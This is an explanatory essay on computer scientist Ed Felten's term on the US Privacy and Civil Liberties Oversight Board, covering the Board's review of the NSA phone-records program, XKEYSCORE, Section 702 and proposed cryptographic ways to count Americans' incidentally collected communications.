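# Ed Felten and technical expertise on the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

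## How a computer scientist came to sit on a board of lawyers, 2016 to 2019

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, or the Board) is a small agency in the US executive branch. It examines how federal counterterrorism programs, many of them secret, affect privacy and civil liberties. Edward W. Felten, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, held one of its five seats from October 2018 to January 2025, according to the agency's page on him, *Edward W. Felten*. He was the Board's first member who was not a lawyer.

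### What the Board can and cannot do

The idea for the board came from the 9/11 Commission. Congress created it in 2004 but put it inside the Executive Office of the President, where the president could remove any of its five members at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. This left the board badly placed to criticize the White House, and in 2007 Congress made it an independent agency. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. Only the chair works full time, and the other four keep their outside jobs, as Felten kept his at Princeton.

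In its oversight role, the Board studies programs that are already running and reports on them, publicly as far as classification allows. In its advice role, it comments, usually in private, on programs that agencies are still developing. It can read classified records, interview officials and ask the Justice Department to subpoena private companies, according to Nextgov's *Trump fills out intelligence oversight board* (2018). It cannot order an agency to change anything, so it makes recommendations and tracks them. For example, its 2014 report on one large program made two recommendations about searches for Americans' data. By February 2016 the Board rated them "being implemented" and "substantially implemented," as Felten noted in his first written answers to senators, *Responses of Edward W. Felten (PCLOB Nominee) to Questions for the Record*. Because the Board can only recommend, it needs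 to be believed, and the people who run a system can easily dismiss a report that describes it wrongly.

The board needs a quorum of three members to open projects, issue reports and conduct other business as a board. It lost its quorum in early 2017. Even at full strength it was tiny. Nextgov put the board's budget request for 2018 at $8 million, compared with more than $50 billion for the intelligence agencies it was supposed to watch.

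### The surveillance authorities

Much of the surveillance that the Board reviews rests on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Act created a special court, the FISA court, which hears the government's surveillance applications in secret and for most of its history heard from no one else. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, with the help of US companies. The court reviews the program's rules once a year, when the government submits a "certification", but does not approve individual targets. Because foreigners write to and call Americans, the program also collects Americans' communications, which officials call incidental collection. An analyst can then search the collected data with a term linked to an American, such as a name or phone number, which is called a US-person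 query.

The National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which dealt with business records, to collect call detail records on nearly every phone call in the country. These records include the numbers, time and length of a call but not its content. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 replaced that program with a narrower one. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order rather than a statute, governs intelligence collection that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) does not cover, most of it abroad. The FISA court does not supervise this collection.

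### From Technology Scholar to Board member

In its early years the Board got technical knowledge from outside experts. It heard from some of them on a technology panel at a public workshop in 2013, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents on these programs. C-SPAN recorded the panel as *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Technical Perspectives*. The government's separate review group on the NSA, by contrast, had no technologist as a member or official adviser, and *Technologists’ Comment to the Director of National Intelligence Review Group* (2013) objected to this.

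Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, joined the Board's staff in February 2016, according to Waxman's notice that month, *Bellovin Appointed Technology Scholar to PCLOB*. He had spent more than twenty years at Bell Labs and AT&T Labs and had been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. In Columbia Engineering's *Bellovin Named First Technology Scholar by Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, he said his job as the first Technology Scholar was to help members understand the agencies' collection and analysis systems "and their implications." In a 2018 post on Columbia University's website, *Ed Felten to be Named as a PCLOB Board Member*, he wrote that he had explained to the staff and the members what he thought the technical facts implied. He was "very explicitly not to set or opine on policy," and the members made the policy decisions.

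That post was prompted by the White House's announcement, on March 13, 2018, that President Trump would nominate Felten and Jane Nitze, a former Justice Department attorney. Trump had already picked Adam Klein, a national security lawyer, as chair. The Board had lacked a quorum since the administration began. Some of the pressure to fill its seats came from the European Commission, because the Board had a role in Privacy Shield, the agreement that let US companies transfer Europeans' personal data to the United States.

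The Senate confirmed all three on October 11, 2018, leaving one seat empty. EPIC, a privacy group on whose advisory board Felten sat, pointed out that the confirmations gave the dormant agency a quorum again. Felten was the first computer scientist to serve on the Board. He had been the Federal Trade Commission's first chief technologist in 2011 and 2012 and deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House from 2015 to 2017. Schultz (2018) writes in *Felten confirmed as member of U.S. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that his White House work covered national security and the social effects of AI.

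### Why overseers might need a technologist

Felten had been making the argument since 2013, first about the FISA court. That August the government released a 2011 opinion in which the court had found some of the NSA's collection illegal. Felten explained the technical part in *NSA, the FISA Court, and Risks of Tech Summaries*, a post on his Princeton research center's CITP Blog. The NSA was tapping the main cables of the internet and searching the traffic for approved patterns, such as a target's email address. It was supposed to capture one message at a time, but its equipment could only capture whole "transactions," such as everything sent between a user's computer and a mail server while the user read email. About one in ten transactions contained messages other than the one that matched. The judges objected to the collection, and even more to how they had learned of it. They wrote that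 this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major program.

Felten was interested in how this could happen without anyone lying. An expert who briefs a judge has to leave out most of the detail, and needs some grasp of both the law and the technology to know what to keep. In an ordinary trial, the other side can cross-examine the expert and expose a bad summary, but the FISA court had only the NSA's summary. In *Written Testimony of Edward W. Felten* (2013), Felten told the Senate Judiciary Committee that October that the NSA's engineers surely knew how their program worked, but that their knowledge reached the court through intermediaries. Someone simplifying in good faith could drop the fact that the judges later found important, and judges without technical advice could not ask the question that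 would have revealed it. He concluded that overseers "must have independent access to robust technical expertise."

This applies to the Board only in part, because the Board can interview the engineers themselves, which the court in practice did not do. But it can still fail to ask them the right questions. A member who has never built a large data system will often not know that "message" and "transaction" are different units, or that a program's legality may depend on the difference. Julian Sanchez, a surveillance specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, made a similar point when he told Nextgov that it was "important to have at least one serious techie among the lawyers," because a program's technical architecture determines what its collection means for civil liberties. The 2011 case supports his view, since the written rule allowed one message but the capture equipment determined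 how many the NSA actually got.

Timothy Edgar, the intelligence agencies' first civil liberties officer, worried more about options that policymakers had never heard of than about lost facts. His example, in The Monkey Cage's *Most lawyers don’t understand cryptography* (2018), was encrypted search. If the NSA wants to query a phone company's database but fears that its questions would reveal an operation, it can give up the query or copy the whole database, including data on irrelevant people. With encrypted search, the agency can instead send encrypted queries to an encrypted database. Mathematics guarantees that only permitted kinds of query work, that the agency gets the answers and no other data, and that the company never learns what the agency asked. Edgar said that policymakers who do not know this is possible treat privacy and intelligence as a direct trade-off.

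Edgar's example is a good one, but it proves less than he wanted. Encrypted search can replace bulk collection only where a company still holds the data when the agency wants it. And a National Research Council committee made up mostly of computer scientists had studied technical alternatives to bulk collection in 2015, but by Edgar's own account it failed to deal adequately with some of the more promising ones. Including technical people makes it more likely that someone will raise such an option, but doesn't guarantee it, and they may disagree about whether it works.

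### Advice or a vote

These arguments all support having expertise, which a board of lawyers can hire. Even Felten, in Princeton Engineering's *Engineering and policy*, had asked only that experts have a direct role in "informing decisionmakers." PCLOB's *Board Staff* lists technology specialists among its employees, including a Senior Technologist, Geoff Cohen, who holds a doctorate. PCLOB's *POLICY TECHNOLOGIST JOB ANNOUNCEMENT* advertised a permanent post at $117,962 to $181,216 a year for someone who had, or could obtain, a top-secret clearance. The announcement is undated, but its figures match the 2024 federal pay scale for Washington, so it probably dates from near the end of Felten's service. Beth Williams, a lawyer who served alongside him, said in 2025 that members had "always relied on a professional staff of lawyers, policy analysts, and technologists." That "always" may be generous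 for the years before Bellovin, but it seems fair for the later Board, whose reliance on staff makes it hard to credit any technical passage in a Board report to Felten alone.

A vote mainly gives a member a say over which questions the Board examines. Felten reminded the senators that new oversight and advice projects need the Board's approval, and a staff technologist works on the projects that the members have chosen. A member also votes on the findings and recommendations, and can publish a separate statement when the majority disagrees, which an adviser cannot do. Bellovin, who had done the adviser's job, welcomed Felten's appointment mainly for this reason, writing on Columbia University's site that technical expertise was finally being valued "at the policy level." Each member, including Felten, has one attorney as a personal counselor, but the members share the staff technologists.

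However, a member has only one of five votes and cannot decide anything alone, and a part-time member with a university job has fewer hours to spend inside a classified system than a full-time employee. In his 2013 testimony, Felten also said that he was not an expert on the law and did not presume to say how best to balance surveillance against privacy. The Board exists to strike that balance. Knowing how a database works helps a great deal in seeing what is at stake, but it does not settle how much privacy a given intelligence gain is worth. A computer scientist has no more authority on that question than the other members.

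### What Felten told the Senate

Felten answered written questions from senators twice, first as a nominee and then as a sitting member. The first set is headed with a hearing date of May 23, 2017, but that date must be left over from an earlier document. The answers refer to the law that renewed Section 702 in January 2018, and Trump did not announce Felten's nomination until that March.

The hardest question in that set was about how many Americans' communications the government collected under Section 702, which nobody outside the government knew even roughly. Senator Mazie Hirono wrote that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had promised an estimate and then gone back on the promise. She asked Felten to commit to reviewing the office's claims about feasibility, helping it find a method, and publishing the findings. Felten replied that the count would be "an appropriate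 and important subject for continued Board oversight," which would likely include a detailed look at any obstacles the agencies named and how to overcome them. He accepted the work in substance but did not promise a public report, which would have needed the votes of other members anyway.

He had been much blunter as a professor. In Felten (2013), *Responses to Questions for the Record*, he told Senator Al Franken that the government could certainly produce a rough number. Analysts could count the US phone numbers in the collected records, identifying them by country and area code, and then adjust for people with several phones and for numbers that belong to foreigners. For calls whose content the government had captured, they could run the same count on the records of those calls. He wrote that agencies with so many mathematicians could surely manage an estimate. A nominee's ordinary caution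 explains some of the difference between the two answers, but the problem had also changed. Much of what Section 702 collects is internet traffic, and email addresses have no country code, so the simple method of 2013 does not carry over.

The second set, Felten (2019), in *Nomination of Edward Felten*, dates from May 2019, when he was up for a full six-year term. It reads much more like a technologist's program. One of his high priorities was to examine how changes in technology affect privacy protection and the government's collection and analysis of intelligence. He named facial recognition as an area where the Board could do some good, and he wanted its work on the phone-records program to inform Congress before a vote on renewal. Much like Edgar, he said that technology creates privacy problems but can also reduce the privacy impact of some programs and help agencies comply with their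 own rules.

Senator Cory Booker asked Felten about the FISA court's outside advisers. In 2013 Felten had suggested that the court retain its own technical expert, and had warned that few experts held clearances unless they already worked for or with the intelligence agencies. The USA FREEDOM Act had since required the appointment of at least five *amici curiae*, cleared outsiders who can argue for privacy or advise the court on a case. The court can appoint an amicus for technical expertise, and the Board helps to recommend candidates. Felten wanted these technical amici to be recognized experts in computer science or another relevant field, above all people from cybersecurity, privacy or data science. He supported using an amicus whenever a case raised new or systemically significant questions, including technical ones. He also suggested that Congress require the court to appoint at least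 one amicus in every annual review of Section 702, though he did not specify a technical one.

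## The review of the NSA's phone-records program, 2019 to 2020

The Board's work on phone records was well under way by May 2019, when Felten told senators that it should inform Congress before the vote. NSA officials had briefed the Board on the program on January 23, three months after the Board regained its quorum, and they returned in March and May. The law that authorized the program was due to expire in December, which gave Congress a deadline.

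On May 31 Klein, Felten and Nitze held a public forum. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Public Forum on the USA FREEDOM Act* (2019) lists among the speakers Susan Landau, a professor of cyber security and policy at Tufts University's Fletcher School, and Jamil Jaffer, who directed a national security institute at George Mason University's law school. Speakers told the members that Congress needed a plan for the expiring provisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Board Considers Three Ways for Congress to Address* (2019). Three weeks later the three members wrote in an opinion piece in The Hill that technology "threatens to overtake analog-era constraints on national-security programs," according to an excerpt on the board's *Events and Press* page.

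Two more lawyers joined the Board that summer, bringing it to its full five members: Aditya Bamzai, a law professor at the University of Virginia, and Travis LeBlanc, a former head of enforcement at the Federal Communications Commission. In February 2020, the Board published its findings in *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program Under the USA Freedom Act*, the clearest public example of technical oversight during Felten's term.

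### How the program worked

The USA FREEDOM Act left phone records with the phone companies. To get any of them, the NSA had to start from a particular phone number or similar identifier, and the FISA court had to find reasonable suspicion that the identifier was linked to international terrorism. The NSA and the FBI prepared the evidence and Justice Department lawyers wrote the application, which often took days or weeks. In an emergency, the Attorney General could approve a number first, and the government then had seven days to apply to the court.

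The Act let the government collect records up to two hops from a starting number. People who were in touch with that number were one hop away, and their contacts were two hops away. The NSA reached the second hop by asking the companies for one hop at a time.

After the court approved a number, the NSA searched the call records it already held from other surveillance, including collection under Executive Order 12333, for anyone in contact with that number. It then sent the companies the approved number and those contacts. The NSA could therefore use data collected without court supervision to determine whose records the companies searched under a court order.

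The companies searched their business records and sent back a record of each matching call in a standard format of about 50 fields. These gave the phone numbers, device identifiers, and the date, time and length of the call. The law barred the companies from including what anyone said, subscribers' names and addresses, or phone locations.

A computer system that the Board's report calls System 1 received the records and checked each one for the code of a valid court order, a date in the date field, and the right format in other fields. If a record failed, System 1 held it for technical staff to examine. If it passed, it went into a database that analysts could search, and the NSA's systems automatically sent any new first-hop number to the other companies to get second-hop records. No one had to look at the first-hop records before that happened.

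The process continued until the court order expired. If a company's records showed that the starting number had called someone new, the NSA sent the new number to all the companies, which might then send back more records. A contact found in the NSA's collection abroad could lead to the same requests.

### A check of format, but not of truth

The NSA described System 1's check as "validation." To an engineer, that can mean merely that data has the right form, but a judge or a Board member could easily take it to mean that the data is accurate. System 1 could not determine whether the call in a record had ever taken place.

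For example, suppose the court approves the number of a man suspected of planning an attack, and he makes one call, to his cousin. A fault in the phone company's software replaces the cousin's number in the record with that of a pizzeria in another state. The wrong number has ten digits, the date is plausible and the code for the court order is correct, so System 1 accepts the record and requests the pizzeria's calls. If 3,000 people have phoned in orders, the NSA now holds records of their calls, though none of them is within two hops of the suspect. It also misses the cousin's contacts, which the court order did cover.

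In this example, all 3,000 records accurately describe real calls to the pizzeria, so checking them would not reveal a problem. The only false record is the one that started the request, and by the time someone finds it, its results are mixed in with everything else. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, likewise told FCW, a trade publication on government technology, that one bad record at the first hop can produce a huge number of bad ones at the second.

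### Errors, deletion and suspension

Between early 2016 and mid-2019, the government sent the FISA court about a dozen notices of problems with the program. Some involved mistakes that could also happen under other surveillance laws, such as leaving information out of an application to the court. The errors in the phone companies' data were more serious and took years to find. According to the Board's report, the delay was partly because the NSA could not verify the companies' records.

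In 2018 NSA analysts noticed irregularities in the data, and the agency concluded that the companies had sent it some records that it had no authority to receive. The NSA said it could not separate these from the rest, so it deleted all the records it had collected under the Act since 2015, except those it had used in intelligence reports. It then resumed collection, ran into further problems and suspended the program in early 2019. It deleted the newer records as well, and that summer it began to dismantle the system.

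In January 2016 the NSA's civil liberties office published a description of the system. It wrote that the agency "plays no role in ensuring" that the companies' records matched real calls, and it described how the system passed first-hop numbers back to the companies. A reader could have worked out from these two facts how an error would spread. The Board, which had just hired Bellovin, might have noticed this, but it lost its quorum a year later.

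Klein, the chairman, drew the general lesson about the risks of this kind of automated architecture in his own statement. Felten, the computer scientist on the Board, did not write it, though he or the Board's staff may have influenced it. The public record does not settle whether they did. At the least, the statement shows that a lawyer can identify a design flaw once someone has explained the design properly.

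The software also provided one safeguard that the program's rules lacked. The court-approved procedures covered how the NSA handled, kept and shared the records, but not how analysts searched them, so under those procedures an analyst did not need a specific reason to search for an American's number. In practice, analysts mainly used a general search tool that required a foreign-intelligence purpose for every query and a justification for any query about an American, because other NSA rules required both. A reviewer who read only the legal documents would have misunderstood how the program treated Americans, as in the 2011 case that Felten had written about, where the equipment collected more than the written rule allowed.

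### What the program collected and produced

From 2016 to 2018, the government obtained 94 court orders for phone records, but only 14 of them, aimed at 11 targets, came in 2018. That year the NSA received 434,238,543 records, including duplicates, which involved more than 19 million phone numbers. It received about 31 million records per order, compared with about 8.6 million in 2016 and 2017, when it received about 685 million records under 80 orders. The comparison is rough because an order can run from one year into the next, but the program was clearly not shrinking as fast as the number of orders.

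Nineteen million phone numbers is far fewer than the old bulk program had covered, but it is still about 1.7 million for each target. Two hops can easily produce totals this large. If a number has been in contact with 1,000 others, and each of those with 1,000 more, the second hop alone reaches a million numbers.

The NSA's published totals overstate how often analysts searched the phone records for Americans. The agency estimated that analysts had searched the records with 22,360 terms linked to Americans in 2016, 31,196 in 2017 and 164,682 in 2018. The search tool let analysts run many terms against several sets of data at once, and it counted every term against every set. If an analyst entered an email address and a US phone number, the NSA counted two searches of the phone records, even though those records contained no email addresses. Some of the fivefold increase from 2017 to 2018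 may therefore come from the way analysts grouped their searches.

The NSA got very little from the records. In about four years it issued 15 intelligence reports that used them, including one after a machete attack at a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, and two after the mass shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, both in 2016. Board staff read 14 of the 15 and found that they were much alike, with charts of a person's contacts and sometimes information about those contacts. The NSA called the total extremely low and told the Board that it would expect thousands or tens of thousands of reports from a program of similar length and cost. Klein, in his statement, put the expected figure at hundreds or thousands. Over the same period, Section 702 surveillance, which also collects the content of communications, contributed to 12,474 reports that concerned Americans.

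The FBI then reviewed what it had learned from the 15 reports. Eleven repeated information already in its files, and two repeated information it had obtained by other legal means. One of the remaining two led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation, and the other led it to vet a person and take no further action. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program*, described the overall result as a single significant investigation.

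According to a New York Times headline on the Board's press page, the program cost $100 million. That averages more than $6.6 million per report, or $50 million for each of the two that told the FBI something new. Both the averages and the count of two are rough. The reports mixed phone records with data from other programs, and it was not always clear which facts came from which source. The FBI also judged the reports' usefulness afterwards, since neither it nor the NSA knew of any feedback from the time.

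The program could still be defended as insurance, because after an attack the NSA felt it had to use every legal authority it had in case one exposed a plot. But the FBI could already get first-hop records with tools such as a grand jury subpoena, then work outwards with a series of individual court orders. That is slower than an automatic system, but an agent decides at each step whether the next request makes sense. The NSA also told the Board that ordinary phone records were unlikely to show a suspect's whole network, because people communicate in other ways. Because of the errors, it was reluctant to rely on these records alone.

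### What Felten and LeBlanc objected to

Felten joined the Board's report except for its constitutional analysis, and LeBlanc joined less of it. In a joint statement, they urged Congress not to reauthorize the program. The Trump administration wanted Congress to renew it permanently, although the NSA had already shut it down. Based on the facts the whole Board had gathered, Felten and LeBlanc had a much stronger case. The program had cost a great deal and produced almost no information that the FBI didn't already have, and its design had led the NSA to collect records it had no right to hold.

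The members disagreed much more sharply about the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the police did not conduct a search when they had a phone company record the numbers a suspect dialed. The case is one basis of the "third-party doctrine," the principle that people generally cannot expect privacy in information they hand over to a company.

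The majority (Klein, Nitze and Bamzai) concluded that *Smith* settled the question and that the program had been constitutional. In *Carpenter v. United States*, in 2018, the Supreme Court had required a warrant for a phone's location history but had left *Smith* in place, and the USA FREEDOM Act kept both location and content out of the program. The majority also compared the program with the earlier one, which had collected records in bulk without a judge's approval of each starting number. They understood the Board to have found unanimously in 2014 that the earlier program was constitutional, and argued that this much narrower one must be too. They pointed out that 67 senators and 338 House members had voted for the Act, and that many of them saw it as a defense of the Fourth Amendment. They did not decide whether the program would have been reasonable if a court considered it a search.

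Felten and LeBlanc said that they had "serious doubts going forward" about whether the program was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, but they reached no conclusion on whether it was constitutional. They thought the facts of *Smith* were too different to settle the question. According to their statement, the police in *Smith* collected the numbers that one man dialed over no more than two days. They did not learn how long his calls lasted, whether anyone answered, who had called him, or whom he had called before the collection began. In 1979 there was also no way to combine his records with other people's to learn more from the whole set.

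This last difference is the most important for large-scale data analysis. A list of one man's calls shows whom he phoned, but millions of linked records can also show who belongs to a group, who connects two groups, and which people are close to a suspect without ever having called him. No single record contains any of this, so a court that compares the records one at a time with those in *Smith* will see little difference. It has to look at the whole collection to see what the NSA could learn.

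But a board of lawyers had already made this point in 2014. Felten and LeBlanc took their list of differences from the Board's report that year, and said that later Supreme Court decisions and changes in technology had strengthened the argument. Felten surely understood the analysis better than his predecessors had, but the argument did not depend on having a computer scientist on the Board.

The two sides also disagreed about what the 2014 report had found. The majority quoted two members of the 2014 Board, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Cook, who had each written that the Board found the program constitutional. Felten and LeBlanc answered that the report itself had reached no such conclusion. They quoted the Board's chairman at the time, David Medine, who had told Congress a few weeks after the report that existing doctrine did "not fully answer" the question. The key sentence in the report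 is that government lawyers were "entitled to rely on" *Smith* until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise. Felten and LeBlanc agreed with that sentence, but it describes what lawyers may reasonably assume, and a court could still rule against a program that meets that standard. Their reading seems better, though Brand and Cook, who took part in the decision, understood it differently.

### Oversight economy

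Felten and LeBlanc also questioned whether the Board should have spent time on the constitutional issue. They argued for what they called "oversight economy," the idea that a small board with limited time and resources should focus where it can contribute most. The NSA had suspended this program, the public already knew its outlines and had debated them, and the FISA court supervised it.

The majority replied that the NSA could start the program again, since Congress was considering whether to renew the law. Some of the facts had been secret until the Board published them, and others were still classified. The FISA court's opinions often stay secret too. Many surveillance programs never lead to a lawsuit, so the Board's legal analysis may be the only independent one that Congress gets. The majority added that the Board's statute explicitly requires it to review whether counterterrorism programs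 comply with the law.

The majority was right that the subject was still relevant, and the statute does give the Board this job. But its constitutional section rests largely on published Supreme Court cases, which Congress's own lawyers could read. Those lawyers could not have worked out how System 1 checked a record, or learned that 13 of the 15 reports contained nothing new to the FBI. The Board had one full-time member, and the constitutional section took time away from programs under Executive Order 12333, about which the public knows much less. Felten's position is also consistent with his 2013 testimony to senators that he was not an expert on the law.

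### What Congress did

Congress had extended the authority to March 15, 2020, in a short-term funding measure, so the report came out less than three weeks before the new deadline. On March 11 the House passed a bill to end the phone-records program and renew other surveillance powers that were about to expire. The authority lapsed on March 15. The Senate passed its own version of the bill in May, but the two chambers never agreed on a final text.

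It is hard to say how much the Board contributed to this outcome, because the NSA had abandoned the program a year earlier and few in Congress were eager to defend it. The lapse left an exception for investigations that had begun before the deadline, but by then the NSA had already started dismantling the system it would have needed to use that exception.

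## Data-analysis tools and the Section 702 report, 2020 to 2023

The Board's next big technical review after phone records was of XKEYSCORE, the NSA's tool for searching intercepted internet data. The resulting report was classified, whereas the phone-records report was public and explained the NSA's software step by step. According to PCLOB's *Oversight Reports*, the Board announced in 2014 that it would examine counterterrorism work under Executive Order 12333, and in 2015 it promised "deep dives" into particular CIA and NSA activities. The XKEYSCORE review was the third deep dive, and the Board finished it in December 2020.

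### How XKEYSCORE works

Most of what the public knows about XKEYSCORE comes from Snowden's leaks. The New York Times reporter Savage (2024) explains in *PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study* that analysts use it to query the data the NSA has gathered, including data collected in bulk abroad under Executive Order 12333. According to a leaked 2008 presentation that Vice describes, a single query could search servers at 150 locations around the world.

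The leaked slides showed that analysts could search for everything linked to a suspect's email address. If they had no suspect, they could search for unusual behavior, such as someone in Pakistan writing in German or someone using encryption where few people do.

Searching by behavior can flag innocent people even when all the data is correct, a problem the phone-records program did not have. In that program, the NSA drew in the wrong people when a phone company's data was false. Suppose a rule scans ten million people, ten of whom are planning an attack. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. The analyst gets nine plotters and about 10,000 other people. To judge the effect on privacy, an overseer has to ask for the error rate and find out what happens to those 10,000 people.

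### LeBlanc's objection

LeBlanc voted against the XKEYSCORE report and explained why in a ten-page statement dated March 12, 2021, which the government declassified that June. In *Privacy Watchdog Board's Secret Report on N.S.A. System Fell Short, Member Says* (2021), Savage wrote that LeBlanc portrayed the Board's work as shoddy and a missed opportunity. According to the national security blog emptywheel (2021), the first gap LeBlanc listed was that the Board had not dealt with artificial intelligence and machine learning.

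LeBlanc also objected to the legal review. The NSA had given the Board a memo from 2016, years after the agency began using XKEYSCORE, and said that the memo was based on legal analyses of the tool. According to FedScoop, a government technology news site, LeBlanc found it "concerning" that the agency would design, build and routinely use any surveillance tool without first putting a legal analysis in writing. He compared the Board's work to a "book report". EFF, a digital rights group, repeated the phrase with approval and complained that the Board's 26-page public text described the surveillance without analyzing it.

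Outsiders can't check whether LeBlanc was being fair to the majority, because so little of the majority's work is public. The Markup found that the Board's public report on Executive Order 12333 gave XKEYSCORE three paragraphs. In them, the Board said it had examined the tool in depth and had sent a classified report and recommendations to the NSA, Congress and other agencies. The study itself, PCLOB's *Report on certain NSA uses of XKeyscore for counterterrorism purposes* (2020), runs to about 99 pages. When the Board released a redacted version, Savage saw nothing newsworthy in it that hadn't already emerged in the dispute over LeBlanc's statement.

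FedScoop reported that LeBlanc was the only one of the five members to vote against the report, so Felten either approved it or abstained. The Board lists no separate statement by Felten explaining his position. It lists one on XKEYSCORE by LeBlanc alone, and one by Felten and LeBlanc together on the public report about Executive Order 12333. Individual members also sent recommendations with the classified study, and some of these may have been Felten's.

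If LeBlanc described the report correctly, having a computer scientist on the Board did not ensure that it examined automated analysis, which complicates the argument that a board needs a technologist. Felten had told senators in 2019 that he wanted to examine how new technology changes the analysis of intelligence, and XKEYSCORE was an obvious place to do it. Yet the member who publicly asked about machine learning was a lawyer. Felten may have pressed the same question in classified meetings, and he spoke more fully about AI in public later, at the Board's 2024 forum.

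### The Section 702 report

The Board could publish far more about Section 702. In 2020 Klein and Felten asked the public for views on surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but the Board lists no separate report from that request. Klein published a white paper on oversight of the Act in 2021, but under his own name. The Board published its full study of Section 702 on September 28, 2023, three months before the law was due to expire.

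By the time the Board issued its Section 702 report, Klein, Nitze and Bamzai had left, and Sharon Bradford Franklin, a lawyer and former executive director of the Board, was chair. Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc formed the majority, and Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno dissented.

*White House privacy advisors just dropped a new surveillance report* (Meyer, 2023) quotes the Board's report as saying that the government had about 246,073 foreign targets in 2022, a 276 percent increase since 2013. The percentage looks like a slip. The government had reported 89,138 targets for 2013, so the 2022 figure was 276 percent of the earlier one, an increase of 176 percent. The number of targets had still nearly tripled, which the Board said increased the risks for people whose communications were collected incidentally.

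In the report, the Board also mentioned a "highly sensitive technique" for collecting data directly from US telecommunications networks, which the NSA had gained permission to use in 2022. The Board said the technique involved new privacy risks and raised "novel and significant legal issues," but did not explain in the public text how it worked.

### Why nobody knows how many Americans are in the data

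The Board could count the targets of Section 702 surveillance, but not the Americans whose communications were collected incidentally. In 2014 it had been troubled by the "unknown and potentially large scope" of this incidental collection, as PBS reported, and had recommended that the NSA count, among other things, the phone calls it acquired with one end in the United States. By 2023, the promised estimate that Senator Hirono had asked Felten about had still not appeared, and the Board had no estimate of its own to publish.

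Without country codes, an analyst trying to find out which of a target's email contacts are American might have to read the messages, look up the accounts or search other databases. Analysts never look at much of what the NSA collects, so the count would expose people whose messages might otherwise have stayed unread. In 2012 the intelligence agencies' inspector general passed this objection on to two senators who had asked for an estimate, and told them that the NSA's leadership agreed with it.

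The objection has some force, but the NSA could estimate the share of Americans without investigating every account. If it drew 1,000 correspondents at random and found that 100 were American, it could put the true share at about 10 percent, give or take two points. That would intrude on at most 1,000 people, once. For comparison, the FBI ran 204,090 searches for Americans in Section 702 data in 2022. A more serious problem with sampling is that analysts would be unable to identify some of the 1,000. If careful Americans are harder to identify than careless ones, the estimate will be too low, and a larger sample won't fix it.

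The result also depends on whether one counts correspondents or messages. Suppose the target exchanged 12 messages with the first stranger, 3 with the second, 40 with the third and 5 with the fourth, and that the second and fourth live in the United States. Half of the correspondents are in the United States, but they account for 8 of the 60 messages, or about 13 percent. Both figures are correct, and an agency could choose whichever looked better.

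### Counting without looking

In 2022, Princeton researchers Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer proposed a way to count incidental collection without investigating anyone, in their paper *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The information needed is already split between two parties. The NSA knows which accounts appear in its intercepts, and companies such as email providers know roughly which country each account's user is in. Neither should give its list to the other, because the NSA's list would expose its targets and a company's would give the government the approximate locations of millions of customers.

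Cryptography lets them compare the lists without revealing them. In a simplified version with one company and the four strangers above, it works like this:

1. The NSA converts each of the four addresses into a number with a public formula, then scrambles the number with a secret key. It sends the company the scrambled numbers, each with its message count in encrypted form.
2. The company does the same to the addresses of all its users in the United States, with its own secret key, and sends those to the NSA.
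3. Each side scrambles the other's list a second time. The NSA also shuffles the company's list before returning it.
4. The company looks for numbers that appear on both lists. It finds two, adds up their encrypted counts without decrypting them, and sends back the encrypted total.
5. The NSA decrypts the total and gets 8.

The matching works because applying the two keys in either order gives the same result, just as 5 × 3 × 7 equals 5 × 7 × 3. An address on both lists therefore ends up as the same number. Anyone can undo a multiplication by dividing, so the real scheme uses an operation on elliptic curves that nobody can practically reverse. The company learns that two of its users matched, but the shuffling hides which two. The NSA learns that 8 messages involved people in the United States, but not which of the four strangers sent or received them.

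The full method works with many companies at once and counts an address only once even if several have it on file. Kulshrestha and Mayer reported that it ran efficiently at the scale Section 702 would require. It resembles the encrypted search Edgar described in 2018, and it addresses the privacy objection well because no analyst has to read a message or look up an account.

The method counts people in the United States, but the law protects American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, so it would miss an American living in Paris and include a French tourist in New York. It also depends on the companies' cooperation and on their location data, which people can disguise. Its use would need rules, because if the NSA submitted a list with a single address, the total would show whether the person using that address was in the United States.

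The government has not published an estimate, by this or any other method, that would settle the question. In April 2025, Laperruque (2025) told a House subcommittee in his *Statement for the Record* that the agencies were still refusing to provide one. He works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wants tighter limits on the program. There is no sign that an estimate has appeared since.

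### Searches for Americans

The Board had much better information about what agencies did with Americans' messages after collecting them. Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023) reports that the Board found the greatest risks came from US-person queries and "batch queries," in which an analyst runs many search terms in one action. The Board considered the FBI's searches the most serious threat to Americans' privacy. With limited exceptions, officials could search for an American without suspecting that person of anything or getting approval from outside their agency.

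The Brennan Center's *Civil Liberties Advocates’ Statement on PCLOB Section 702 Report* (2023) quotes the report's finding that improper searches about civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021. Laperruque listed other recent improper searches, which covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, a state judge who had reported civil rights violations to the FBI, and people an intelligence analyst had matched with on a dating app.

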